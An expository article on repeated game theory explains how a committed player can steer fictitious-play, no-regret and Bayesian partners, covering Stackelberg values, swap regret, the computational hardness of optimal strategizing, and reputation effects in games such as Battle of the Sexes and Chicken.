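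People's memories seem to fall between these cases. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* fits a learning model to three experimental data sets and estimates that people carry over between about 80% and 100% of the weight of past experience from one round to the next. Suppose column is a fictitious player who discounts old observations in this way and has seen only B for a long time. If it keeps 80% of the weight each round, it switches after five rounds of A. At 95% it takes 22 rounds, and at 100% the wait has no upper limit. The estimated range therefore includes both partners who switch quickly and partners who practically never switch.

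### When the wait pays

The same calculation works for other games. Let *L* be the number of rounds that row loses, *w* its payoff per round while it waits, *g* its payoff once column accommodates, and *y* what it would get each round by yielding. Row breaks even after

*T* = *L* × (*g* − *w*) / (*g* − *y*)

rounds. With discounting, it gains from holding out if *δ* to the power *L* is above (*y* − *w*)/(*g* − *w*). So a quick learner helps, and so do a long game, a cheap wait and a large gain at the end of it.

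Here is how the running example compares with Littman and Stone's versions of Chicken and the assurance game. In each game, the column player learns by fictitious play and starts with ten imagined observations that favour the action the row player wants it to abandon.

| Game | Row always | Rounds lost | Row catches up by round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | plays A | 21 | 42 | 0.967 |
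| Chicken | goes straight | 11 | 14 | 0.864 |
| Assurance game | cooperates | 11 | 17 | 0.905 |

Perhaps surprisingly, holding out pays off soonest in Chicken. A crash in that version pays 1, only half a point less than swerving, and the driver who gets his way earns 3.5. If a crash paid −10 to each driver, row would lose far more in every crash, but so would column, and a single one would be enough to make this column player swerve. Row would then catch up by the seventh round. The harm that makes holding out expensive also speeds up a partner who learns from it. (A row player who is wrong about the partner learning would of course keep crashing.)

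All of this depends on accommodation being the learner's best reply, and the learner takes longer to switch when accommodating is only slightly better. Suppose resentment takes half a point off column's payoff from matching on A. Each round of A then adds only half a point to column's score for A, so a fictitious-play learner with ten imagined B's takes 41 rounds to switch, and row needs 82 rounds to break even.

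In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player who always cooperates therefore teaches a learner to defect. Arslantas and colleagues simulated this game with a player who knew the Q-learner's rule and could track its estimates. When both players were ordinary Q-learners, they cooperated about 95% of the time. The informed player roughly doubled its own discounted payoff, and cooperation fell to 60%. It chose its actions based on the learner's current estimates, which let it defect while the learner often cooperated, a result it could not have achieved with any fixed action.

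### One patient player among many

Suppose row meets 100 column players in rotation instead of a single partner. Each learns by fictitious play, starts with ten imagined B's and learns only from its own games. If they play nobody else, row has to meet each of them 21 times, which takes 2,100 rounds, and it breaks even after 4,200. The discount factor it needs rises from 0.967 to about 0.9997. If row never meets the same partner twice, it takes the early loss with each one and never gets the later benefit, unless new partners can look up its record.

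The committed player's prospects are worse if the column players also meet other row players who play B. A column player who meets the committed player once in every 100 games will put the chance of A at about 1%. Economists often use this kind of reasoning to justify assuming that learners in a large population act myopically, choosing whatever gives the highest payoff now without trying to influence anyone.

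Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, examined that assumption by adding one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own encounters, much as fictitious players do. He found that the rational player sometimes has a reason to accept a lower payoff now for the sake of later rounds. A learner who changes action because of the rational player then plays the new action against other people, who may change in turn, so the rational player can influence people well beyond its own partners.

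Ellison found that in games with two players and two actions, this contagion favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, that is the equilibrium whose action is the better choice against a partner equally likely to play either action. If matching on X pays both players 2 and matching on Y pays both 1, a fictitious player who has seen ten Y's needs to see six X's before it switches to X, while one who has seen ten X's needs to see 21 Y's before it switches to Y. When a player who has switched to X meets one still playing Y, each adds an observation to the other's count, but the one playing Y needs far fewer to switch.

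The risk-dominant equilibrium can be the worse one. In Littman and Stone's assurance game, cooperating and defecting are equally good against a partner who does each half the time. If a lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, defecting would become risk-dominant. A patient player who wanted to move a population to cooperation would then be working against the contagion, which would spread defection.

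In Battle of the Sexes, neither match has this advantage. The usual test for asymmetric games is to multiply what each player would lose by switching alone, which gives 2 for both matches (2 × 1 for A and 1 × 2 for B). So Ellison's result gives row no reason to expect A to spread through a population more easily than B.

### Sticking to the wrong policy

A learner adapts to whatever policy the committed player follows, even if another policy would serve that player better. Suppose row commits to playing A and B with equal probability. Row then plays A too rarely for A to be column's best reply, so column learns to play B and row earns 0.5 a round. That is less than row would get by giving way entirely, and less even than the 2/3 it would get in the mixed equilibrium. Row is as inflexible as a player who always chooses A, and column learns equally well, but row earns only a quarter as much.

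If row played A just over two-thirds of the time, column would eventually switch to A, but very slowly. When row plays A 70% of the time, column's score for A gains on its score for B by an average of only 0.1 a round. A fictitious player with ten imagined B's would take about 210 rounds on average to switch for the first time, ten times as long as if row always played A. It might also switch back after an unlucky run of B's. Once column has settled on A, row gets an average of 1.4 a round instead of 2.

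In other games, always repeating one action can be the mistake. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, give an example in which row chooses between U and D and column, a fictitious player, chooses between L, B and R:

| | Column plays L | Column plays B | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
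| **Row plays D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players use fictitious play, they settle on U and L, and row gets 6. If row always plays D, column learns to play R, and row gets 7. But row would much prefer column to play B, which column will do as long as row plays U between one-sixth and 70% of the time. Row can do this by repeating one U and five D's, which gives it an average of 14.17 a round if column breaks ties in row's favour. A row player committed to D would never find this out, because column would keep playing R, its best reply to D, and row would keep getting 7.

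## What is the most that can be got from a no-regret learner?

In that last game, row can get 14.17 a round from a fictitious player, which is row's Stackelberg value when it can commit to a mixed strategy. Deng and colleagues worked out whether row can get as much from other learners whose regret stays small, and whether it can do better by changing its pattern partway through.

### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

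Let *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ be what row and column play in round *t*, and let *u*₂ be column's payoff. Column's regret after *T* rounds is

R(*T*) = max over *b* of Σ *u*₂(*a*ₜ, *b*) − Σ *u*₂(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

A learner is no-regret if R(*T*)/*T* shrinks to zero as *T* grows, whatever row does. If the learner randomises, the definition uses expected regret. The name is a little misleading, since total regret can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than *T*.

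Regret is calculated with row's actions held fixed. A column player who matches row on A for 1,000 rounds has zero regret, even though it would have earned twice as much if both had played column's preferred action.

Fictitious play does not meet the definition. A row player who knows the rule can predict column's next action and play the other one every time, so column earns nothing. Row ends up playing A in about two-thirds of the rounds, so column would have earned about 2/3 a round by sticking to either action. Row also earns nothing, but the guarantee has to hold against any partner, including a spiteful one. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that every learner who never randomises has the same weakness.

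Multiplicative weights meets the no-regret condition if the learning rate suits the length of the game. Hartline's version uses a rate of √(ln *k*/*T*) for *k* actions and *T* rounds. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, the rate is about 0.0083 and column's regret is at most 333. A learner that keeps the rate at 0.1 however long the game lasts is not a no-regret learner, because its worst-case regret grows in proportion to *T*.

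Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much column could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, choosing the replacement separately for each action:

S(*T*) = max over *π* of Σ [ *u*₂(*a*ₜ, *π*(*b*ₜ)) − *u*₂(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ],

where *π* is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. One such rule replaces everything with the same action, so swap regret is never smaller than regret, and every no-swap-regret learner is also a no-regret learner.

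Mean-based learning describes what the learner does next. Let *σ*(*b*) be the total that action *b* would have earned against row's play so far. A learner is *γ*-mean-based if it plays *b* with probability at most *γ* whenever *σ*(*b*) is more than *γT* below the total for some other action. It is mean-based if *γ* shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Published definitions differ over whether the totals include the current round. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) shows that either version converts into the other with only a small change in *γ*.

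A fictitious player is mean-based, since it always plays the action with the highest total, but it is not a no-regret learner. Multiplicative weights can be both. The Q-learner described earlier is not mean-based, because it switched away from B after a long run of matches on B, while B's total was still far ahead.

### The Stackelberg value as a floor

Let V be row's Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any *ε* > 0, row can secure at least (V − *ε*)*T* − o(*T*) against any no-regret learner, where o(*T*) is an amount that becomes negligible relative to *T* as *T* grows.

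Row does this by repeating its best commitment with the same kind of small shift that Muthukumar and Sahai recommend, so that the reply it wants is better for column than any other reply by at least some margin *m*. Each wrong reply then adds at least *m* to column's regret, so column can make at most R(*T*)/*m* of them.

Huck and Müller's game shows what the shift costs. If the leader plays S with probability 1/2 + *d* instead of exactly half the time, it gives up 1.6*d* of its 5.60 a round, and S becomes better than C for the follower by 3.2*d*. A follower with regret R can then choose C at most R/(3.2*d*) times, and each time costs the leader 3.20. The leader's total loss is at most

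1.6*dT* + R/*d*,

which is smallest when *d* = √(R/1.6*T*). Over 10,000 rounds against a follower with a regret of 100, the leader should play S about 58% of the time and can count on 5.35 a round. Over a million rounds with a regret of 1,000, it should play S 52.5% of the time and can count on 5.52.

With the best choice of *d*, the loss grows like √(R*T*), faster than the follower's regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) finds that a loss of about this order is unavoidable in general.

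The argument fails if no shift makes the wanted reply strictly better. Deng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that column has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that another action (or a mixture of others) always equals or beats. Suppose column could also come to the boxing and sulk, which gives column the same payoffs as coming cheerfully but gives row 0. Row's Stackelberg value is still 2, because by convention an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. But row cannot make sulking worse for column than coming cheerfully, so a no-regret learner may sulk forever.

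Regret accumulates from the first round, so the floor applies only to a row player who commits at the start. Suppose the two have matched on B for 1,000 rounds and row then plays A for another 1,000. Always playing B would have earned column 2,000, and always playing A only 1,000. Column can therefore play B throughout, leaving row with nothing in the second half, and still have no regret. A no-adaptive-regret learner, which keeps its regret small over every long stretch of rounds, could not do this.

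### When the Stackelberg value is also the ceiling

Against a no-swap-regret learner, row can't do better than V*T* + o(*T*), even if it reacts to everything the learner does. We can see why by grouping the rounds by column's action. In the rounds where column played *b*, row played its own actions in certain proportions. If column's swap regret is negligible, *b* must be nearly a best response to those proportions. Row could have committed to the same proportions in a one-shot game and received the same reply, so its average payoff in those rounds can't be much above V. This holds for each of column's actions, so row's average over the whole game can't be much above V either.

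Playing the Stackelberg strategy in every round is therefore optimal against such a learner, up to a vanishing loss. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) also notes this.

Row can earn more than its Stackelberg value for a long time before the ceiling takes effect. In an example of Hartline's, the learner chooses between Left and Right. Row earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns, say, 0.01 when it plays Right and row plays Up, and 0 otherwise. Row's Stackelberg value is 0. But if row always plays Up, each round of Left adds only 0.01 to the learner's swap regret. A learner whose average swap regret is still 0.005 a round could be playing Left half the time, giving row an average of 0.5 a round.

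The ceiling holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, A and B. Such a learner has three possible swaps: replacing every B with A, replacing every A with B, or doing both at once. Ordinary regret covers the first two, because each amounts to playing a single action throughout. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains, so it is negligible too. Deng and colleagues prove the same ceiling for constant-sum games, where the learner's guarantee directly limits what is left for the row player.

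In Battle of the Sexes, row can always play A and needs none of this machinery. The number of mismatches then equals column's regret, so row earns 2*T* − 2R(*T*). No plan can earn more than 2*T*, because row's Stackelberg value of 2 is also its highest payoff in the table. With 10,000 rounds and Hartline's learning rate, the regret bound of 333 guarantees row 1.93 a round, but row would actually lose only about 167 rounds and average 1.97. In a game of a million rounds, the learner would use a slower rate and row would lose about 1,670 rounds, or 0.17% of the game instead of 1.7%.

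The same is true of Littman and Stone's versions of Chicken and the assurance game, where the Stackelberg values of 3.5 and 3 are the highest payoffs in their tables. The ceiling rules out more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner loses something every time it cooperates, so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, and its opponent can average only negligibly more than the payoff from mutual defection. The Q-learner in Arslantas and colleagues' study could keep cooperating with an informed opponent only because it does not guarantee no regret.

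Battle of the Sexes also shows why a learner might prefer to stop learning. Two no-regret learners can earn at most 3 a round between them, the total from either match, so at least one averages 1.5 or less. That player would gain by committing, which secures nearly 2 a round if the other keeps learning. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study when neither of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to commitment. For almost all games, this requires a pure Nash equilibrium. Battle of the Sexes has two, but one player still gains by switching, so having a pure equilibrium isn't sufficient.

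### Earning more by switching

With three actions, a no-regret learner can have a large swap regret. Deng and colleagues use the following game, in which 0.1 stands in for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Mid | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

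Row wants to play Bottom while column plays Right, but column's best response to Bottom is Mid. If row commits to playing Top less than half the time, column plays Mid and row gets −2. If row plays Top between half and about 91% of the time, column plays Right, but row averages at most 0 because it plays Top so often. Above 91%, column plays Left and row gets 0. So row's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and column always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Row plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

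| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Row earns | Column's totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

Row earns an average of 0.9 a round instead of 0. It earns nothing in the first half, but it gives Mid such a bad record for column that Mid takes the whole second half to catch up with Right.

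A multiplicative-weights learner switches actions more gradually when two actions' total payoffs are close, so row loses a little payoff around each switch. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against every mean-based learner and that row's average payoff approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

Row plays Top and Bottom equally often, and choosing between them at random with equal probability is also one of its best fixed policies. With random mixing, row would play Top half the time when column plays Right, and its gains and losses would cancel out. Row gains only from the order of its moves, which lets it play Bottom whenever column plays Right.

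Column has little or no regret, because it earns 0 over the whole game and would also have earned 0 by always choosing Mid or always choosing Right. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 more in each of the last 450 rounds by replacing Right with Mid. A no-swap-regret learner in effect starts a new record of payoffs when it starts playing Right. As Hartline explains, Mid then looks attractive almost immediately and row's plan fails.

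Row needs to know the length of the game, because if it keeps playing Bottom after round 1,000, column moves to Mid and row loses 2 a round. Row can't easily start again either, because Left is 450 points behind by then and gains only 0.1 each round that row plays Top. Left would need 4,500 rounds of Top to catch up, and row would lose 2 in each of them.

This kind of plan can benefit row only if row's favourite outcome is one that column would not choose if it knew what row was doing. In coordination games like the running example, column's best response to row's favourite action produces row's favourite outcome, so row gains nothing by misleading it. For auctions, however, Durmann and Kleber describe an earlier result in which a seller sets low prices at first, so that a mean-based bidder learns to bid aggressively, and then raises the prices. The bidder keeps bidding because of its past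 gains.

In general, a mean-based learner's next move depends only on the differences between its running totals. For a learner with three actions, we can draw these differences as a point on a plane divided into three regions, one for each action. Row's choices move the point, and row's earnings depend on which region the point is in. The order of row's choices within a region doesn't matter, so row only has to plan where the point crosses the borders. Deng and colleagues showed that finding the best path is equivalent to finding the best plan, among those row fixes in advance, that works against every mean-based learner, but they left open how to find it.

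Brown and colleagues calculate a limit that applies to every no-regret learner. They consider all the joint patterns of play in which column could not have gained by playing one action throughout, and use a linear program to find the pattern that is best for row. For the game above, this gives about 1.05 a round. Some no-regret learner will let row reach the limit in any game, but they had to design that learner specially, and in some games no mean-based learner gives row as much. (From the learner's side, *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that multiplicative weights can be a needlessly poor choice of rule.)

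### Facing two learners at once

The floor can disappear when row faces two learners, because they also have to learn about each other. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They can match in two ways, and a third player, the leader, earns 0 if they match the first way and 1 if they match the second. The leader's Stackelberg value is 1, because the usual convention picks the equilibrium that the leader prefers. But if the learners match the first way in round one, they can keep doing so forever without regret, and the leader earns nothing.

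D'Andrea has a second example that does not depend on the optimistic convention. The third player gets 0 from either match, 1 from one kind of mismatch and −1 from the other. In every Nash equilibrium of the learners' game, the third player averages 0. But the learners can also repeat a three-round cycle of one match, the other match and then the mismatch that gives the third player −1. Each learner matches in two rounds out of three, as it would have with its best single action, so neither has any regret. The third player averages −1/3.

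Both examples are rather extreme, because the third player has only one action and can't influence anyone. D'Andrea also proves a positive result for leaders with more than one action. If the learners have no internal regret (a close relative of swap regret), a leader can secure nearly its correlated Stackelberg value by repeating a fixed strategy. This value is the most the leader can get from committing to a strategy if the others then play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

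### When row does not know what column wants

So far row has known column's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, row can't guarantee the Stackelberg value without this knowledge. Even if row knows that column has one of two payoff tables, for every plan there is a no-regret learner with one of those tables against which row falls short of the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to *T*.

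The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose that resentment lowers column's payoff from matching on A by either 0 or 2, and row doesn't know which. If it is 0, row should play A and can get nearly 2 a round. If it is 2, column will never match on A, so row should play B and take 1. Suppose column keeps playing B in either case. If row tests A for a fixed share of the game before giving up, it wastes that share when column is resentful. If it tests A for only a vanishing share, it ends up with about 1 a round when column isn't resentful, half of what it could have had. Column has no regret in either case, because B has the higher total by the end. (It also needs a standard no-regret rule to fall back on in case row persists.)

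Row can do better if it knows more about how column learns. Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough for row to estimate column's payoffs accurately within a vanishing share of the rounds, then commit to a strategy at a safe distance from the point where column would change its reply. They give two cases in which row can get such an estimate, assuming it sees the probabilities with which column chooses its actions and not just the actions themselves.

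In one case, column has two actions and always shifts its probabilities towards the better reply to row's last move. Row can then find the point at which column changes its reply by repeatedly halving the range. In the running example, row might play A with probability 1/2 and see column shift towards B, then try 3/4 and see it shift towards A. After two more tests, at 5/8 and 11/16, row knows that the threshold lies between 0.625 and 0.688. (It is 2/3.)

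In the other case, row knows the formula and step sizes that column uses to turn payoffs into probabilities. Each change in column's probabilities then reveals something about column's payoffs, and row can learn what it needs by trying each of its own actions often enough to average out any noise.

Brown and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from repeated play. If row could find its Stackelberg strategy by asking column for best responses, then row can also find it by playing against any no-regret learner, although this may take exponentially many rounds. Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they describe the earlier results as covering narrower classes of learners, such as those whose regret is small at every point in the game. A column player who ignored a long test of A at the start would not belong to that class.

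The exponential delay comes from the learner's memory, because each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones before column responds to it. Against no-adaptive-regret learners, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of questions. Brown and colleagues also describe a game that row can learn quickly against any no-swap-regret learner but only in exponential time against a mean-based one. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) sets row the more modest goal of finding a commitment that no small change would improve.

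If row has a prediction of column's payoffs, it can test the prediction before committing. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proposes playing slightly to either side of the predicted threshold. If column's replies differ, the threshold must lie in between, and row can commit. If they are the same, row returns to an ordinary no-regret rule, having used a vanishing share of the game for the test. This method assumes that column is a no-adaptive-regret learner, which settles on its best response to each test soon enough for the test to be useful.

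Column may not know its own payoffs either. In Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, both players learn what they like from noisy rewards, and the follower sees the leader's move before choosing. For any pair of learning rules, there are games in which at least one player falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round. If two replies are almost equally good for the follower, it may confuse them for most of the game and lose little, while the leader loses a great deal. Donahue and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard that allows for small mistakes by the other player. Measured against this standard, both players can keep their total losses to order *T*^(2/3).

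A follower who knows its payoffs and plans ahead has a reason to hide them. A patient buyer may turn down a price it would happily pay in order to get a lower one later. Against such a buyer, a seller who can commit to a pricing policy gains nothing from learning and does best to offer the same price every time. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, argue that pricing is unusual. In games with random payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. In their model, the leader knows how likely each type is and can commit to how it will use what it learns.

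### The difficulty of computing the best plan

Even a row player who knows both payoff tables and the learner's exact rule may be unable to work out the best sequence of actions. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved this for multiplicative weights. For some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in *T* can always find a sequence whose total payoff is within *cT* of the best, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few computer scientists believe it, but nobody has disproved it.) Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game.

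In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended the result to every mean-based learner that follows a fixed rule and whose *γ* shrinks fast enough. Letting row use mixed strategies doesn't help, even if its target is only the best sequence of pure actions.

The construction resembles the switching plan above. It starts with a network of points, some of them linked. For each point, row has one action that activates it and another that harvests it. Activating a point earns row nothing, but it raises column's total for a corresponding action. Row earns a payoff from harvesting as long as column plays that corresponding action, and harvesting gradually uses up the total. If row activates two linked points, other actions become attractive to column, and row earns nothing while column plays them. Row therefore has to find a large set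 of points with no links between them, which is a problem known to be hard.

Finding the best fixed policy is much easier. For each of column's actions, row can use a linear program to find the best mixture to which that action is a best response, and then pick the best of the results. Row can therefore compute its Stackelberg strategy quickly in a large game where the best switching plan is too hard to compute. In zero-sum games, row can also find a near-optimal sequence easily by playing a best response to column's current probabilities in each round, which brings row's total within column's regret of the best possible.

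The hardness results apply to specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so they don't rule out planning in a small game like the running example. They also depend on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier.

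## Can a flexible player profit by passing for an inflexible one?

The learners discussed so far respond to row's actions regardless of the reasons for them. A rational column player may wonder whether row is unable to play B or is only pretending to be. How much row can gain by pretending depends on whether column is at all unsure which is true, and on how much column cares about the future.

### Repetition without doubt

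Suppose two rational players repeat Battle of the Sexes with no fixed end, and neither doubts that the other is rational and free to switch. Always matching on A is an equilibrium, and so is always matching on B. Alternating between A in odd rounds and B in even ones, whatever has happened before, is also an equilibrium, because a player who breaks the pattern spoils one match and gains nothing later. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, calls such equilibria time-dependent because the strategies depend on the round number.

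Many more equilibria depend on threats. For example, two players with a discount factor of 0.99 might plan to mismatch on purpose for 50 rounds and then alternate, and to play the mixed equilibrium forever if either breaks the plan. Following the plan gives each player a discounted average of about 0.9 a round. A player who matches early gets 1 once and then 2/3 a round, so both follow the plan despite the 50 wasted rounds.

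According to the folk theorem, patient enough players can reach any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets more than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff its partner can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. In the running example, this is 2/3 for both players, because the partner does the most harm by mixing as it would in the mixed equilibrium. Row could therefore average anything from just over 2/3 to 2.

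Stubbornness doesn't help row escape from a bad equilibrium. If both players expect to match on B forever and row plays A ten times, column can treat this as ten mistakes and go on playing B. Column is certain that row is flexible, so nothing row does can change that belief.

Economists know this problem from the chain store game. An incumbent firm has shops in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. If the rival stays out, the incumbent gets 2 and the rival gets 0. If the rival opens, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which leaves the incumbent with 0 and the rival with −1. In the last town the incumbent has no more rivals to deter, so it shares, and the rival opens. A price war in the second-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the incumbent shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier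 town. But suppose there are 1,000 towns and the incumbent has fought in the first 100. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that the prediction that it will share has by then failed 100 times in a row.

David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed a solution in 1982. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the incumbent is a commitment type, a player that always plays one fixed strategy, in this case fighting. An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would reveal that it isn't the commitment type. In equilibrium, the rivals stay out until the last few towns, and the number of those towns doesn't grow with the size of the chain.

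### At most eleven rounds

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a much more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. A patient player faces a series of opponents who each play once and have seen all earlier play. The opponents think it possible that the patient player always plays the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it then gets close to its Stackelberg value or more in every Nash equilibrium.

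The proof needs only Bayes' rule. In the running example, let *μ* be column's current probability that row is the type that always plays A. Let *φ* be the probability that column gives to seeing A in the next round, which includes the chance that a flexible row will play A. When row does play A, column's successor updates to

new *μ* = *μ* / *φ*,

because the commitment type was certain to play A. A column player who plays only once will choose B only if *φ* is at most 2/3. So every time a column player fails to accommodate and row plays A, *μ* rises by a factor of at least 1.5. Suppose it starts at 0.01. It can't exceed 1, so the number of failures *n* must satisfy 0.01 × 1.5ⁿ ≤ 1, or

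*n* ≤ ln(0.01) / ln(2/3) ≈ 11.4.

Row therefore loses at most 11 rounds by always playing A. In the worst case it loses the first 11, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its average payoff is then 0.99¹¹ × 2, or about 1.79. A flexible row player can also always play A, so it gets at least 1.79 in any equilibrium. That rules out both alternation and always matching on B.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general form of the bound, which includes what the patient player earns while it waits. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, the column player swerves once it thinks the chance of the row player going straight is above one half. The row player then crashes at most six times and is guaranteed at least 3.35 a round, out of a possible 3.5.

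The starting doubt can be very small. The table gives the longest possible wait and row's guaranteed payoff in the running example.

| Initial chance that row is committed to A | Most rounds lost | Payoff if *δ* = 0.99 | Payoff if *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| 1 in a million | 34 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
| 1 in a trillion | 68 | 1.01 | 1.87 |

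Even if column initially puts the chance that row is inflexible at one in a trillion, row is guaranteed slightly more than the 1 it would get by giving way. Column's belief grows by multiplication, so making that initial chance a thousand times smaller adds only about 17 rounds.

The wait may be much shorter than the bound. If column expects a flexible row always to play B, a single A proves that row is inflexible, and the next column player accommodates. An A is weaker evidence if column expects a flexible row to play it often. But if column expects A much more than two-thirds of the time, column accommodates anyway.

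Rasmusen gives an example in which one surprising move is enough to pass for inflexible, and both players benefit. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 100 for 20 rounds. If they match, each earns the number they chose, and if they don't, each loses 500. Suppose they expect to match on 5 every time, but each thinks the other might be fixed on some other number. If one player chooses 100 in the first round, the other will infer that this player is stuck on 100 and follow. Each loses 500 in the first round but earns 100 in each of the remaining 19, for a total of 1,400 instead of the 100 they would have earned by matching on 5.

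Column only has to be convinced that row will play A, not that row is inflexible. If column expects even a flexible row to play A, it accommodates from the first round, and *μ* stays at 0.01 forever.

Li and Pei (2020) note in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* that in Battle of the Sexes and Chicken, row has no reason to stop pretending to be inflexible once the pretense has worked. A firm with a reputation for quality does have a reason to stop living up to it, because it can save money by cutting quality while customers still trust it. Wolitzky describes a result for games with this kind of temptation. If customers see quality only imperfectly, the firm will cut it now and then, and its reputation will eventually disappear.

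The bound holds only if column thinks the right commitment type is possible. A small chance that row always plays B would not help row. But the bound still holds if column also suspects any number of other types. This matters because Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist could justify almost any outcome of a repeated game by inventing a suitable type.

### How this partner differs from a simple learner

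In Levine and Fudenberg's model, the opponents are Bayesians who know the game, work out what a flexible row player would do and update their beliefs accordingly. They can give in much faster than the learners described earlier, since a Bayesian who thinks there is a 1% chance that the row player is committed may give in after seeing A played once.

Bayesian learners are also much less forgiving than fictitious players. A fictitious player eventually switches to A if row keeps playing A, however many B's it has seen. A Bayesian who has seen row play B even once rules out the type that always plays A, and no number of later A's will change that.

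This last feature disappears if column thinks that row's type can change. Wolitzky describes a model in which the long-run player's type has a small chance of being redrawn each round. Suppose this chance is 1% and 1% of new types are committed to A. After a lapse, row can start again with a reputation of about one in 10,000, and in the worst case it would need a little over 20 rounds to rebuild its reputation.

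The opponents also need to know what happened before they arrived. With a shared record, row gives up payoff to build its reputation once, instead of teaching each partner separately.

### A partner who also plans ahead

An opponent who plays only once will play A as soon as it expects A, but one who will play again may still choose B.

Row can only show what it does while column holds out, so column can be sure that row will play A against B and still not know what row will do if column plays A. Column may suspect that row plans to play A until column gives in and then punish it. Wolitzky explains that no number of A's can refute this suspicion, because a row player with that plan would have played the same A's.

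Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, constructs an equilibrium that depends on such a fear. In a version for the running example, the row player is flexible with probability 80%, committed to A with probability 10%, and indifferent to the outcome with probability 10%. All three types play A as long as both players follow the plan. Column plays A for 39 rounds, plays B in the fortieth, and then repeats the cycle.

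If column skips its B, the indifferent type turns against it, and column gets only 2/3 a round from then on. Skipping would save column one point every 40 rounds, or 0.025 a round. But it carries a 10% risk of losing a third of a point in every later round, an average loss of about 0.033 a round. A patient column player therefore sticks to the plan. Playing B in protest wouldn't help row, because it would prove that row isn't the committed type, and the pair would then match on B forever. So row averages 1.95 instead of 2, even if it is more patient.

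In Schmidt's example, the patient player averages 9.5 instead of 10, a small loss that occurs even though both players want the same outcome.

### Conflicting interests

Schmidt found that the argument for reputation still holds if the game has conflicting interests, meaning that row's favourite commitment leaves column with only its minmax payoff even when column plays its best response. No later punishment could leave column with less, so it risks nothing by accommodating. It will hold out only if it expects row to give way fairly soon, and that becomes harder to believe each time row plays A.

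The running example fails the test because column can get 1 if row always plays A, which is more than column's minmax payoff of 2/3. Chicken passes. If row always goes straight, column gets 1.5 by swerving, and row cannot hold it to less. The chain store game passes too, because a rival who stays out gets 0, which it can always guarantee itself. The assurance game fails by a wide margin, since a partner who accommodates gets 3 and its minmax payoff is only 1.

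Row's reputation is most reliable when accommodating is worst for column, because a column player who gains more from accommodating has more to lose if row later turns against them.

Schmidt proved that in games with conflicting interests, row gets nearly its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium if row is sufficiently more patient than column. In every other nontrivial game, some beliefs about row's type allow an equilibrium in which row falls short of that payoff.

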